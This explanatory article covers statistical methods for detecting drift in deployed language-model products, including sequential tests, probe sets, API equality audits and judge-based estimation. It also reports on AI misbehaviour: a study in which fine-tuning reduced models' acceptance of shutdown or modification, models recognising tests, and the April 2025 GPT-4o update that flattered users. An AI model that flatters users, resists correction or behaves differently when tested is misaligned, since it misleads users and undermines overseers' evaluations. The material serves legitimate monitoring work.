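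An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the developer runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. If a dashboard repeats the test whenever new data arrive, the chance of at least one false alarm rises. Li measured this effect on scores from a language model that graded answers. A common method, which repeats a test on the latest scores after each new one, gave false alarms in 75% of streams of scores in which nothing had changed.

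E-values solve this problem, and they are easiest to understand as a bet. The shop starts with one imaginary dollar and bets, conversation by conversation, that the abstention rate has risen from 10% to 15%. It multiplies its money by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 each time the assistant abstains, and by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944, each time the assistant answers. If the true rate is still 10%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the shop looks. The e-value is the amount of money the shop has, and reaching 20 dollars is evidence of a change at the 5% level.

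If the rate has risen to 15%, the money grows by about 1.2% per conversation and reaches 20 dollars after roughly 245 conversations. But if it has risen only to 12%, the money tends to shrink in the long run, and the shop has about a one in three chance of never reaching 20 dollars. The best bet depends on the size of the change, so practical methods spread the money over several bets or adjust the bet as data arrive. The guarantee also assumes that each new conversation has at most a 10% chance of abstention, given everything that came before. Repeated messages from one frustrated customer can break this assumption.

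A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimation. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes it as an estimate that stays valid under continuous monitoring. At the 95% level, the probability that every interval in the sequence contains the true value is at least 95%. The shop can watch the interval for the abstention rate narrow over the weeks and stop at any time, but each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval computed once from the same data.

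A single bet works badly if a product runs normally for a long time before it changes. After 1,000 ordinary conversations, the shop would typically have about 0.00002 dollars left. If the rate then rose to 15%, it would need more than 1,100 conversations, instead of 245, to reach 20 dollars. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every observation and tracking either the total or the largest amount. The developer can control false alarms through the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 10,000 dollars, a false alarm takes at least 10,000 conversations on average.

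Here too, a stronger guarantee against false alarms means slower detection. In the shop's example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 dollars makes the guarantee ten times stronger but delays detection by about 190 conversations. A developer could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but then the delay typically grows with how long the product ran before the change.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) reports that researchers have used e-values and confidence sequences to monitor the accuracy, calibration and fairness of deployed prediction models. In Li's experiments, an e-value test detected a new version of the grading model in all 60 runs. A Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, kept its false alarms within the agreed limit but detected the change only 8% of the time.

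### When the past affects the present

Many of these calculations assume independent observations. Xie argues that this assumption is wrong for a deployed language model, because users respond to earlier answers and the model responds to a growing history. Xie treats each completed interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, all of which may depend on what came before. The developer reduces each interaction to a score, such as whether the user corrected the answer, and looks for a change in the distribution of scores given earlier ones. The method raises an alarm when a statistic computed from all scores so far crosses a threshold.

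Dependence between days can make false alarms much more common. Suppose 30% of one day's deviation in the abstention rate carries over to the next, perhaps because customers with unsolved problems come back. Over many days, the sum of deviations then varies about 36% more than it would if the days were independent. A CUSUM limit that in theory gives a false alarm every 465 days would give them more often. The shop can check this by running the method on past data from a stable period. Xie's article sets out a framework but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much such a method would improve on simpler ones.

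Setting a baseline is even harder for a system that is meant to change, such as an assistant that remembers its users. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned by asking one another questions. The right answers to 40 questions stayed the same, and those to another ten changed over time. A control chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms simply because the agents kept learning. A chart that recalculated its baseline from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided these alarms.

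A moving baseline gradually absorbs a lasting shift, and once the shift fills the whole window, it counts as normal. Helm and colleagues tested this by making one agent start giving a useless stock reply up to 75% of the time. The chart raised a clear alarm when the agent switched over ten steps, but when the switch took 800 steps, the signal stayed mostly within the limits, even though the other agents' answers became less accurate and did not recover. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline moves.

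Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. They prove a version of this for adaptive charts, but the proof assumes, among other things, that observations are independent, which isn't true of their simulated agents. They also ran the repeated trials with a simple substitute for the language model to save money.

Gradual change can go unnoticed even without an attacker. If the shop's abstention rate rises by 0.1 points a week, it will be more than 5 points higher after a year, but a chart that compares each week with the previous four would never show a difference of more than about 0.25 points. The shop can keep two baselines, a moving one to detect sudden faults and a fixed one from the time of its evaluation to reveal slow drift. The fixed baseline will raise more alarms about harmless changes, but it shows how far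 the product has moved from the evaluation conditions.

### Detecting changes in the text itself

All these methods need a number to monitor, so they can miss a change that nobody thought to measure. Embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, offer a broader check. A developer can compare the average embedding of recent conversations with that of the baseline, or train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on conversations it hasn't seen, something has changed.

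An alarm based on movement in the average embedding is hard to interpret. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and usually none of them corresponds to a single idea such as refunds or politeness. The same movement could come from a new topic, longer messages, another language or a new greeting at the top of each answer. A change in a few conversations may also barely move the average. If gift-card conversations grow from zero to 2% of traffic, the average embedding moves only 2% of the distance between those conversations and the rest.

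*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings with a method that people can read, in which a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about what may have changed and the monitor bets on the answers. Both methods adjust their bets as new texts arrive, and 30 texts from before the change were enough to keep false alarms under control.

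In a test on restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The readable method found the question of whether a review mentions ambiance, and it detected the shift faster than the embedding method. A fixed monitor that looked for ambiance in the embeddings from the start was slow, which suggests that describing an expected change in words doesn't reliably identify the right direction in the embeddings.

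The result was different for a real product, an AI tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that drafts clinical notes for doctors to edit. Zhou and colleagues compared rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The embedding method detected the change sooner than the readable one, but its alarm would have looked the same whether the notes had improved or become worse. The readable method showed that doctors were reorganizing the notes and deleting unnecessary material less often. The hospital's AI team found this more useful, and many of the doctors said that the notes had improved.

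Zhou and colleagues warn that the language model's explanation may name something that changed along with the real cause, so an expert has to interpret it. A developer who has only an embedding alarm can start by reading the conversations that the classifier most confidently labels as new. If they share something, such as a question about gift cards, the developer can add it to the list of intents and track it directly.

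## Did the users change, or did the system?

A shift that is more than noise can have two different causes. If the shop's assistant gets fewer conversations right than it did in spring, customers may be bringing harder problems, or the assistant may be handling the same problems worse. Live traffic alone can't separate these causes, because the shop never observes today's customers using last spring's assistant.

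A change in the system can also change what users ask, because users adapt to the product. If the assistant gets better at refunds, customers may start to trust it with disputed claims that they used to take to staff. Those claims could then lower its score, even though the assistant had improved.

### Splitting the fall in the shop's score

Suppose refunds grow from a fifth of the shop's traffic to half, and the assistant also gets worse at them.

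| Intent | Old share | New share | Old quality | New quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 30% | 94% | 94% |
| Account access | 30% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Refunds | 20% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 88% | 76.2% |

To split the fall of 11.8 points, the shop first works out what the score would have been if only the mix had changed: 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 81.2%. The new mix therefore accounts for 6.8 points, and the lower accuracy on refunds accounts for the other 5.0. With $w'_i$ and $q'_i$ as the new shares and qualities, the general formula is

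$$Q' - Q = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,q_i + \sum_i w'_i\,(q'_i - q_i)$$

The split depends on the order of calculation. If the shop first applies the new accuracy to the old traffic mix, the score falls to 86%, so the system accounts for only 2.0 points of the drop and the mix for 9.8. The two answers differ by 3.0 points because 30% of traffic moved to refunds and accuracy there fell by 10 points (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03), a loss that neither change would have caused alone.

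Both orders are valid, but they measure different things. The 5.0 points are what the shop would gain today by restoring refund accuracy to 70%, which is the figure to use when deciding whether a repair is worth the money. The 2.0 points are what the shop would have lost from the system change if customers had kept asking for the same things. Averaging the two orders treats both causes equally and gives 8.3 points for the mix and 3.5 for the system, but the 3.5 is neither the gain from a repair today nor the loss if customers' requests had stayed the same.

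The new refund accuracy is also an estimate. If it comes from 400 newly labelled conversations, the 10-point fall has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so the system's part is 5.0 points, give or take 3.3.

A larger problem is that this calculation counts any change in the mix of requests within an intent as a system change. Suppose the assistant handles 80% of simple returns and 40% of damage claims correctly. If damage claims grow from a quarter of refund requests to half, refund accuracy falls from 70% to 60% even though the assistant treats every request as before. In that case, the change in mix accounts for all 11.8 points.

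### Four ways to hold one side fixed

| Method | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe set | The requests | They become less like what customers now ask |
| Replay of old requests | The requests, taken from real logs | Customers' later messages respond to the old answers |
| Held-back traffic | The kind of customer and the period | It works only for changes that the developer controls |
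| Narrow segments | The kind of request, approximately | Requests can still differ in ways the logs don't record |

A fixed probe set is a list of requests that the developer repeatedly sends to the live product without changing them. The shop could send 200 refund conversations every day from test accounts, through the same router, help pages and tools that customers use. If accuracy on these probes stayed at 70% while accuracy on live refunds fell to 60%, a change in the requests would be the more likely cause. If both fell, the shop should look for a system change. If only probe accuracy fell, customers might have learned to work around the fault, or the probes might cover cases that are now rare.

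Replay uses saved customer requests, which are more realistic than invented ones. It works well for single questions but less well for conversations. If the old assistant asked for an order number and the new one asks for an email address, the customer's saved reply no longer makes sense. The shop can replay only the last turn with the original history, or have a model play the customer, which adds variation. The shop also has to stop replayed conversations from issuing refunds again. Using stored tool results prevents this, but then the test no longer covers the tools.

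With held-back traffic, the shop releases a new version but keeps a small random share of customers on the old one. Both groups then contain similar customers in the same weeks, so a lasting difference in quality comes from the version. The comparison can also show whether the new version changed what people ask about. If refunds made up half of the conversations in the new group and a fifth in the old one, the new version would have caused the difference, whereas if they made up half in both groups, the cause would lie outside the new version.

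Holding back a small share of conversations gives the shop only a small sample of the old version. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a month and holds back 5%, the old version gets 500, of which about 250 concern refunds. If the shop labels these and compares them with 250 labelled refund conversations from the new version, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, just small enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. The shop also can't hold back changes its supplier makes to the model behind both versions, or edits to help pages that both versions search.

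The shop can compare accuracy within narrow segments, such as simple returns by existing customers or damage claims, without any new traffic. In the example above, this would show that accuracy hadn't changed on either. But each further division leaves fewer conversations per segment.

### Daily reruns and their noise

In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe a system that reruns tests daily at Yellow.ai, the chatbot company where they work. A model turns a written description of an agent's job into test conversations, 52 per agent on average. Each contains scripted customer messages, invented tool results and conditions for passing, such as checking eligibility before asking why the customer wants to cancel. GPT-4.1 plays the agent and judges the transcripts. When a test fails, a model rewrites the part of the prompt it labels as the cause, and the operator reviews the new version.

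In daily tests of 35 agents over three weeks, 728 of 735 runs had no failures. Chaitanya and Gundakaram attribute the other seven to drift in the model's behaviour, but they don't report how often an unchanged agent fails by chance. The runs contained roughly 38,000 test conversations, so one chance failure per 5,500 conversations would be enough to produce seven failed runs. Repeating each failed test several times on the same day would have helped to distinguish drift from chance.

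They also report "99% production reliability", which is the share of simulated runs without a failure, not the share of customers who got the right outcome. The simulator doesn't use the live tools, so the reruns wouldn't reveal a broken refund tool.

LiveNerf, an independent project, tests the common suspicion that companies quietly weaken their models after launch. To choose its test questions, the project asked Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 science and mathematics questions four times. The model was always right or always wrong on about 97% of them, and such questions are poor at revealing small changes. The project kept 78 of the others and has run them daily through Claude Code since 24 September 2026 (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*).

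Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The last result had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the data don't rule out a real fall of up to 5 points. But these 78 questions are unusually sensitive. If the answers to all the others stayed the same, a 5-point fall on these would lower the score on the whole pool by less than 0.2 points.

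The project also keeps the version of Claude Code fixed, which isolates changes in the model and its servers. It would probably miss faults in new versions of Claude Code, such as the prompt line behind some of the complaints in April 2026. Measuring what users experience requires testing the version they have.

Coding tasks are closer to what Claude Code's users do, but they cost more to run. One public tracker gave the agent 50 tasks from SWE-bench a day, which would have cost 100 to 150 dollars at API prices. A single day's success rate can have a margin of error of 14 points at that sample size, so the tracker needed weekly averages to detect moderate changes. DailyBench spent only 5 dollars a day to test five models four times daily, but even that expense led it to stop after 40 days, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

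### Measuring drift in a model's dispositions

Fixed probes can also measure how a model tends to behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses three sets of questions. Thirty questions test whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't need, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. A further 35 test whether the model refuses harmful requests. A second model judges whether each answer is "aligned", meaning the answer a safe model should give. Drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

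To measure the noise, Kaplan had every version of each model answer all the questions twice. On the questions about resources and influence, two sets of answers from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The judge contributed little to this noise, since it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same answers. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge.

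Kaplan also calculates the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was roughly 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. A "no drift" result therefore means only that any drift was probably smaller than that threshold.

A judge that makes mistakes can still measure change if its error rates stay the same. In the earlier formula for classifier error, the difference between the two observed shares is $s - f$ times the true change. The judge's constant bias therefore cancels out, although the change still looks smaller than it is. Kaplan concludes that the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it scores.

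This argument fails if the error rates change along with the model, as they can for refusal detectors. Comparing a model with itself can't reveal this, so people also need to label a sample of answers from both versions.

Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can answer with or without reasoning first. The table shows the drift, in percentage points, on the questions about resources and influence, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice.

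| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on but gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. In a separate experiment at the same 75% level, allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning, usually too few for it to finish, removed about four fifths of the drift.

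Kaplan suggests several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training more influence over the answer. Reasoning also raised the scores of all versions, which left less room for differences, but this effect is too small to explain a gap of almost 30 points. The model's reasoning was about as aligned as its answers, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions.

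A developer should therefore run probes at every reasoning setting that customers may get. If the shop turned off reasoning to save money, the change might expose drift that had happened months earlier. Kaplan tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, so reasoning may hide a different amount of drift in the much larger models behind most products.

### Has the supplier changed the model?

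A developer who uses a model through an API can study only its answers. In an early study that drew wide attention in 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Critics objected that the study had confused a change of format with a loss of ability. In the coding test, for example, an answer failed if it didn't run exactly as written, and the June version of GPT-4 often added formatting marks around code that worked. The study also compared versions that were openly different, so it didn't test for silent changes.

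Later research looked for changes in models whose names had stayed the same. Kaplan cites a 2026 audit in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a general test. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which they match. If $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two answers from the copy, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ between two from the API, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ between one from each, the distance between the models is

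$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

The measured difference between the two groups of answers is close to zero if both come from the same model. To see how large it can get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate it each time. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models differed from the versions Meta had published. Some differed more than a completely different model would have. The test doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so it doesn't show whether these services were worse.

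Some providers may mix a cheaper model with the advertised one, which makes the change harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes comparing one API answer per prompt with several from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank when all the answers are ranked together. The test works only for open models that the auditor can run.

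Running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced this to 14 cents by sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities that the model assigned to possible first tokens. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the necessary probabilities.

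*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a newer method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. When an auditor sends such a prompt repeatedly at the lowest randomness setting, the answer alternates between the two words. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one word appears every time. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One of these changes matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one.

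B3IT can often detect a single step of extra training, a change customers would probably never notice. A B3IT alarm is therefore a good reason to rerun quality tests but weak evidence that the product has become worse.

These tests also help customers of resellers, who may pay for one model and get another. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. Five such questions, asked 250 times in total, usually detected when one of 16 models had been completely replaced by another, for less than 5 cents per audit. But a changed system prompt or setting could also cause a false alarm. Passing a test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, notes that equality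 testing covers only the answers in the sample.

### How fixed probes lose their value

Fixed probes miss new kinds of request, such as the gift-card questions, and their reference answers go out of date. The probes also become too easy as models improve.

Developers can make their probes less reliable by using them to repair the assistant. PRISM rewrites a prompt until it passes the tests, so a later pass is partly due to fitting the prompt to those conversations. The shop should keep a second set of test conversations that nobody uses to improve the assistant.

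A provider or a model may also treat probes differently from ordinary requests. Miao and colleagues note that a dishonest reseller could recognize an audit and send only those requests to the genuine model. Models can sometimes recognize tests too. In Kaplan's study, two judges gave the questions an average of 6 out of 7 for resembling a test. Answers to the most test-like questions about resources and influence drifted about as much as answers to the others, which suggests that recognition didn't shape those results. But the study didn't cover a model that hides drift on purpose. Probes drawn unpredictably from real conversations would be harder to recognize.

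Replacing probes breaks the series of scores, because the new set may be harder. The shop can avoid this by adding recent conversations every few months and running the old and new sets together for a while. If the assistant scores 70% on the old set and 64% on the new one in the same week, the shop knows the 6-point difference comes from the questions and can start a new baseline at 64%.

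## When does an earlier evaluation stop holding?

Once the shop knows whether a change came from its customers or its system, it can decide how much of its pre-release test to repeat. Some of the old results may still be valid.

| What changed | What the old test still shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shares of tested intents | Quality on each intent | Reweight the old results |
| Customers make a new kind of request | Quality on the other requests | Label some of the new requests, and give a range until then |
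| The system | Quality of the old system | Rerun the test |
| The standard of correctness | How often the assistant followed the old rule | Correct the labels, then rerun the test |

The prompts a model receives can change even if the developer doesn't change the product. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) distinguishes this from a model update, which changes how well the model performs.

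### Reweighting the old results

Suppose the shop's mix of billing, account and refund requests moves from 50/30/20 to 30/20/50, as in the earlier example, but the assistant handles each intent as well as before. The shop can keep the quality it measured for each intent and weight those figures by the new shares, which gives 81.2% overall. It should stop quoting 88%, even though every result in the original test was correct.

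The new figure is less certain than the old one because half of it now depends on the 400 refund conversations, a fifth of the test. To measure the loss, the shop gives each test conversation a weight equal to its intent's new share divided by its old share. The weight is 0.6 for billing, 0.67 for account access and 2.5 for refunds. If $v_j$ is the weight of conversation $j$, the effective sample size is

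$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2} = \frac{2{,}000^2}{3{,}127} \approx 1{,}280$$

The 2,000 conversations therefore carry about as much information as 1,280 in the new proportions. The formula understates the loss because it treats all conversations as equally variable, while refund results vary more than the others. The margin of error rises from 1.4 points to 2.3, the same as for a fresh test of about 980 conversations in the new proportions. The cheapest remedy is to label more refund conversations; another 600 would raise the effective sample size to about 2,460 and reduce the margin to 1.6 points.

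### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting is valid only if quality within each intent hasn't changed. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes the same assumption when it estimates scores for a deployed model, where the distribution of outcomes for a given request profile must stay the same even if the mix of profiles changes.

Finer categories can show that this assumption is false. In the earlier example, damage claims, which the assistant handles worse than simple returns, grew from a quarter of refund requests to half, so the true overall score was 76.2%, not 81.2%. Reweighting gives the right score if the shop treats the two as separate intents. But the test contains only 100 damage claims, each now weighted by 5, so the effective sample size falls to about 1,010. Splitting an intent is worth this loss of precision when the assistant handles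 some of its parts much better than others.

The shares can also appear to change because of a fault in the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They estimated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the fraction of predicted leavers who left with the fraction of actual leavers the model identified. When users really became less active, reweighting gave an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. In another test, a simulated database fault set activity to zero in half of the records. Reweighting then did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.16 instead of 0.09, because it treated active users as inactive.

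If a new version of the shop's intent classifier started to label billing questions as refunds, reweighting would lower the overall score even though neither the customers nor the assistant had changed. The shop should therefore check a sample of the labels before reweighting.

### A range for untested requests

Now suppose gift-card questions grow to 15% of traffic, while the other 85% keeps the 30/20/50 mix. The overall quality is

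$$Q = 0.85 \times 0.812 + 0.15 \times q_{\text{new}}$$

where $q_{\text{new}}$ is the quality on gift cards. The test contained no such questions, so $q_{\text{new}}$ could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the overall quality could be anywhere between about 69% and 84%. Sampling error in the old results adds about 2 points at each end.

The shop may suspect that gift-card questions resemble billing questions, which would put the total at 83%, but it can't confirm this from the old test. If staff label 100 gift-card conversations and find 60 correct, the estimate becomes 78%, with a margin of about 2.5 points, which reduces the range from 15 points to 5.

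The width of the range equals the share of untested traffic, so an untested intent that makes up 1% of requests adds only one percentage point of uncertainty to the average. It may still need its own test if a flaw could have serious consequences, such as letting one customer spend another's gift card.

### When to rerun the test

Reweighting can't correct for a change in the system or in the standard of correctness, because the old quality measurements no longer apply. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. Of the 400 refund conversations in the test, 120 concern purchases made 15 to 30 days earlier, so their correct outcome changes. The assistant originally got 90 of these 120 right and 190 of the other 280.

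| Assistant after the policy change | Score with old labels | Score with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Still applies the 30-day rule | 280 of 400 (70%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) |
| Applies the 14-day rule in 90 of the 120 cases and the 30-day rule in the rest | 220 of 400 (55%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |

With the old labels, the assistant that ignores the new policy appears better. The shop has to correct the 120 labels before it reruns anything.

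How much to rerun depends on what changed. An edit to the refund page mainly affects refunds, so 400 conversations may be enough, whereas a new model can affect all 2,000. Reusing the same conversations gives a more precise comparison than drawing new ones. Suppose a new model breaks 32 answers and fixes 20, so that it gets 268 of the 400 right instead of 280. The fall of 3 points has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. With two separate samples of 400, the margin would be 6.4 points. The shop can make this comparison only if it kept the result of every test conversation, not just the total.

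### How evaluations age

A test can gradually lose its value even if the model and the task's name stay the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran 19 open models on 12 collections of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering biomedical questions. They used each model's score on tasks from one period to predict its score on later tasks.

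Scores on older tasks predict new scores less accurately. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, predicting a month's score from the score on problems 12 months older gave more than twice the error of predicting it from the previous month's score. In the yearly comparisons, using only the latest score gave errors about a third smaller than the usual practice of averaging all earlier scores.

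An old score can be too high or too low. Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer papers when predicting scientific citations, but better on newer articles when answering questions about the news. The errors in the scores also grew smoothly with age, so no particular age marks the point where a score stops being useful. Gilda and Gilda recommend giving every score an expiry date, which a developer has to set by deciding how much error is acceptable.

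### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Drift in a signal isn't enough to show that customers are worse off. Suppose the shop splits its long refund page into three shorter ones with the same text. The overlap between the old and new sources falls to zero, yet customers get the same answers as before.

Serious harm can also occur without drift. Suppose the shop's bank starts to reject refunds to expired cards, but the refund tool still reports success. Some customers don't get their money, yet the trace of a failed refund shows the same intent, sources, model, tool calls and cost as the trace of a successful one, so none of the signals change. The shop could find out only from complaints or by comparing its records with the bank's.

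The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of data columns may hardly affect a prediction model, while a short delay in updating one important column may seriously harm it. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes existing shift detectors for raising alarms about shifts that don't make the model worse. A drift alarm is most useful for deciding which conversations to label next.

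### Estimating quality with few labels

Labels are expensive, so developers often have a model judge the answers. The judge can grade every conversation, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference corrects for these mistakes using a small number of human labels. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j\right)$$

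Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of a large sample that the judge passes. In a separate random sample of $m$ conversations, $\hat{Y}_j$ is the judge's verdict on conversation $j$ and $Y_j$ is the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The sum measures how much more often the judge passes conversations than people do, and subtracting it removes the judge's average bias. Unlike the earlier correction for classifier error, this one doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

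Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 conversations. Staff and the judge then both grade another 300. The judge passes 27 that staff fail and fails 6 that staff pass, so its pass rate is too high by 21 in 300, or 7 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 78%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Using only the 300 human labels, the margin would be 4.7 points. The shop still needs human labels, but using the judge saves it from labelling about 180 more conversations to reach the same margin.

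The correction works only if the labelled sample comes from current traffic. Suppose the judge is too generous by 12 points on refunds and by 2 points on everything else. Its average bias is 4 points when refunds make up a fifth of the traffic and 7 points when they make up half. If the refund share rose from a fifth last spring to half this month, and the shop corrected this month's score with last spring's labels, the score would still be 3 points too high. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) gives similar advice about a test that a company built from its own traffic: anyone who reuses the method with other requests should compare the judge with human graders again.

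Developers can also combine this correction with continuous monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises the running error rate above its normal level by more than a set tolerance. The method uses a few true labels and many machine-made ones to compute a lower bound on the error rate, which stays valid however often the developer checks it. With a normal error rate of 12% and a tolerance of 3 points, the shop would raise an alarm once the lower bound passed 15%. A large shift that left the error rate at 13% wouldn't trigger the alarm.

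### Why some changes are invisible without labels

Methods that use no current labels have to assume something about the cause of a shift. Besides reweighting, Leest and colleagues tested optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and assumes that the outcomes stayed the same. This worked well for the database fault, where the estimate had an error of only 0.05. But when users actually became less active, more of them left the service, and the error rose to 0.41. Recorded activity fell in both cases, so it was impossible to tell from the data alone which method to trust. Leest and colleagues propose logging faults in the data pipeline, then using old data with known outcomes to reproduce those faults and any changes in the users.

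Another approach is to look for disagreement between models, on the theory that they disagree more on requests they can't handle. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* develops such a method and proves that it detects deterioration under certain assumptions about the shift. The shop could still be misled if two models read the same outdated help page, because both would give the same wrong return period of 30 days.

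If a refund policy changes but the help pages still describe the old one, no method can detect the change from the requests and answers alone, because neither has to change. Someone has to supply the new rule, either through labels or through a record of policy changes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o in several ways before an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

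The offline evaluations, which test a model on saved prompts, generally looked good, including those that test behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the groups, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI also had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, although its researchers were working on related problems. When it had to choose, OpenAI relied on the good evaluation and A/B results over the testers' unease.

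OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model's behaviour was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

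The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the ratings in the A/B test probably favored the sycophancy that training on ratings had helped to create. Collecting more ratings would have measured user approval more precisely without revealing the sycophancy.

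OpenAI wrote that people had also started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. An overly agreeable answer may do much more harm to someone who is thinking of stopping a medical treatment than to someone who wants a birthday poem. Giving more weight to personal advice couldn't have solved this problem, because none of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy.

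OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems, even if A/B tests looked good. Three months later, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that the new fast model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on saved prompts, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The similar falls suggest the offline test had become a reasonable guide to real use. However, OpenAI had trained the model using sycophancy scores on similar conversations, so the live figures are stronger evidence of improvement.

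### Tests built from real traffic

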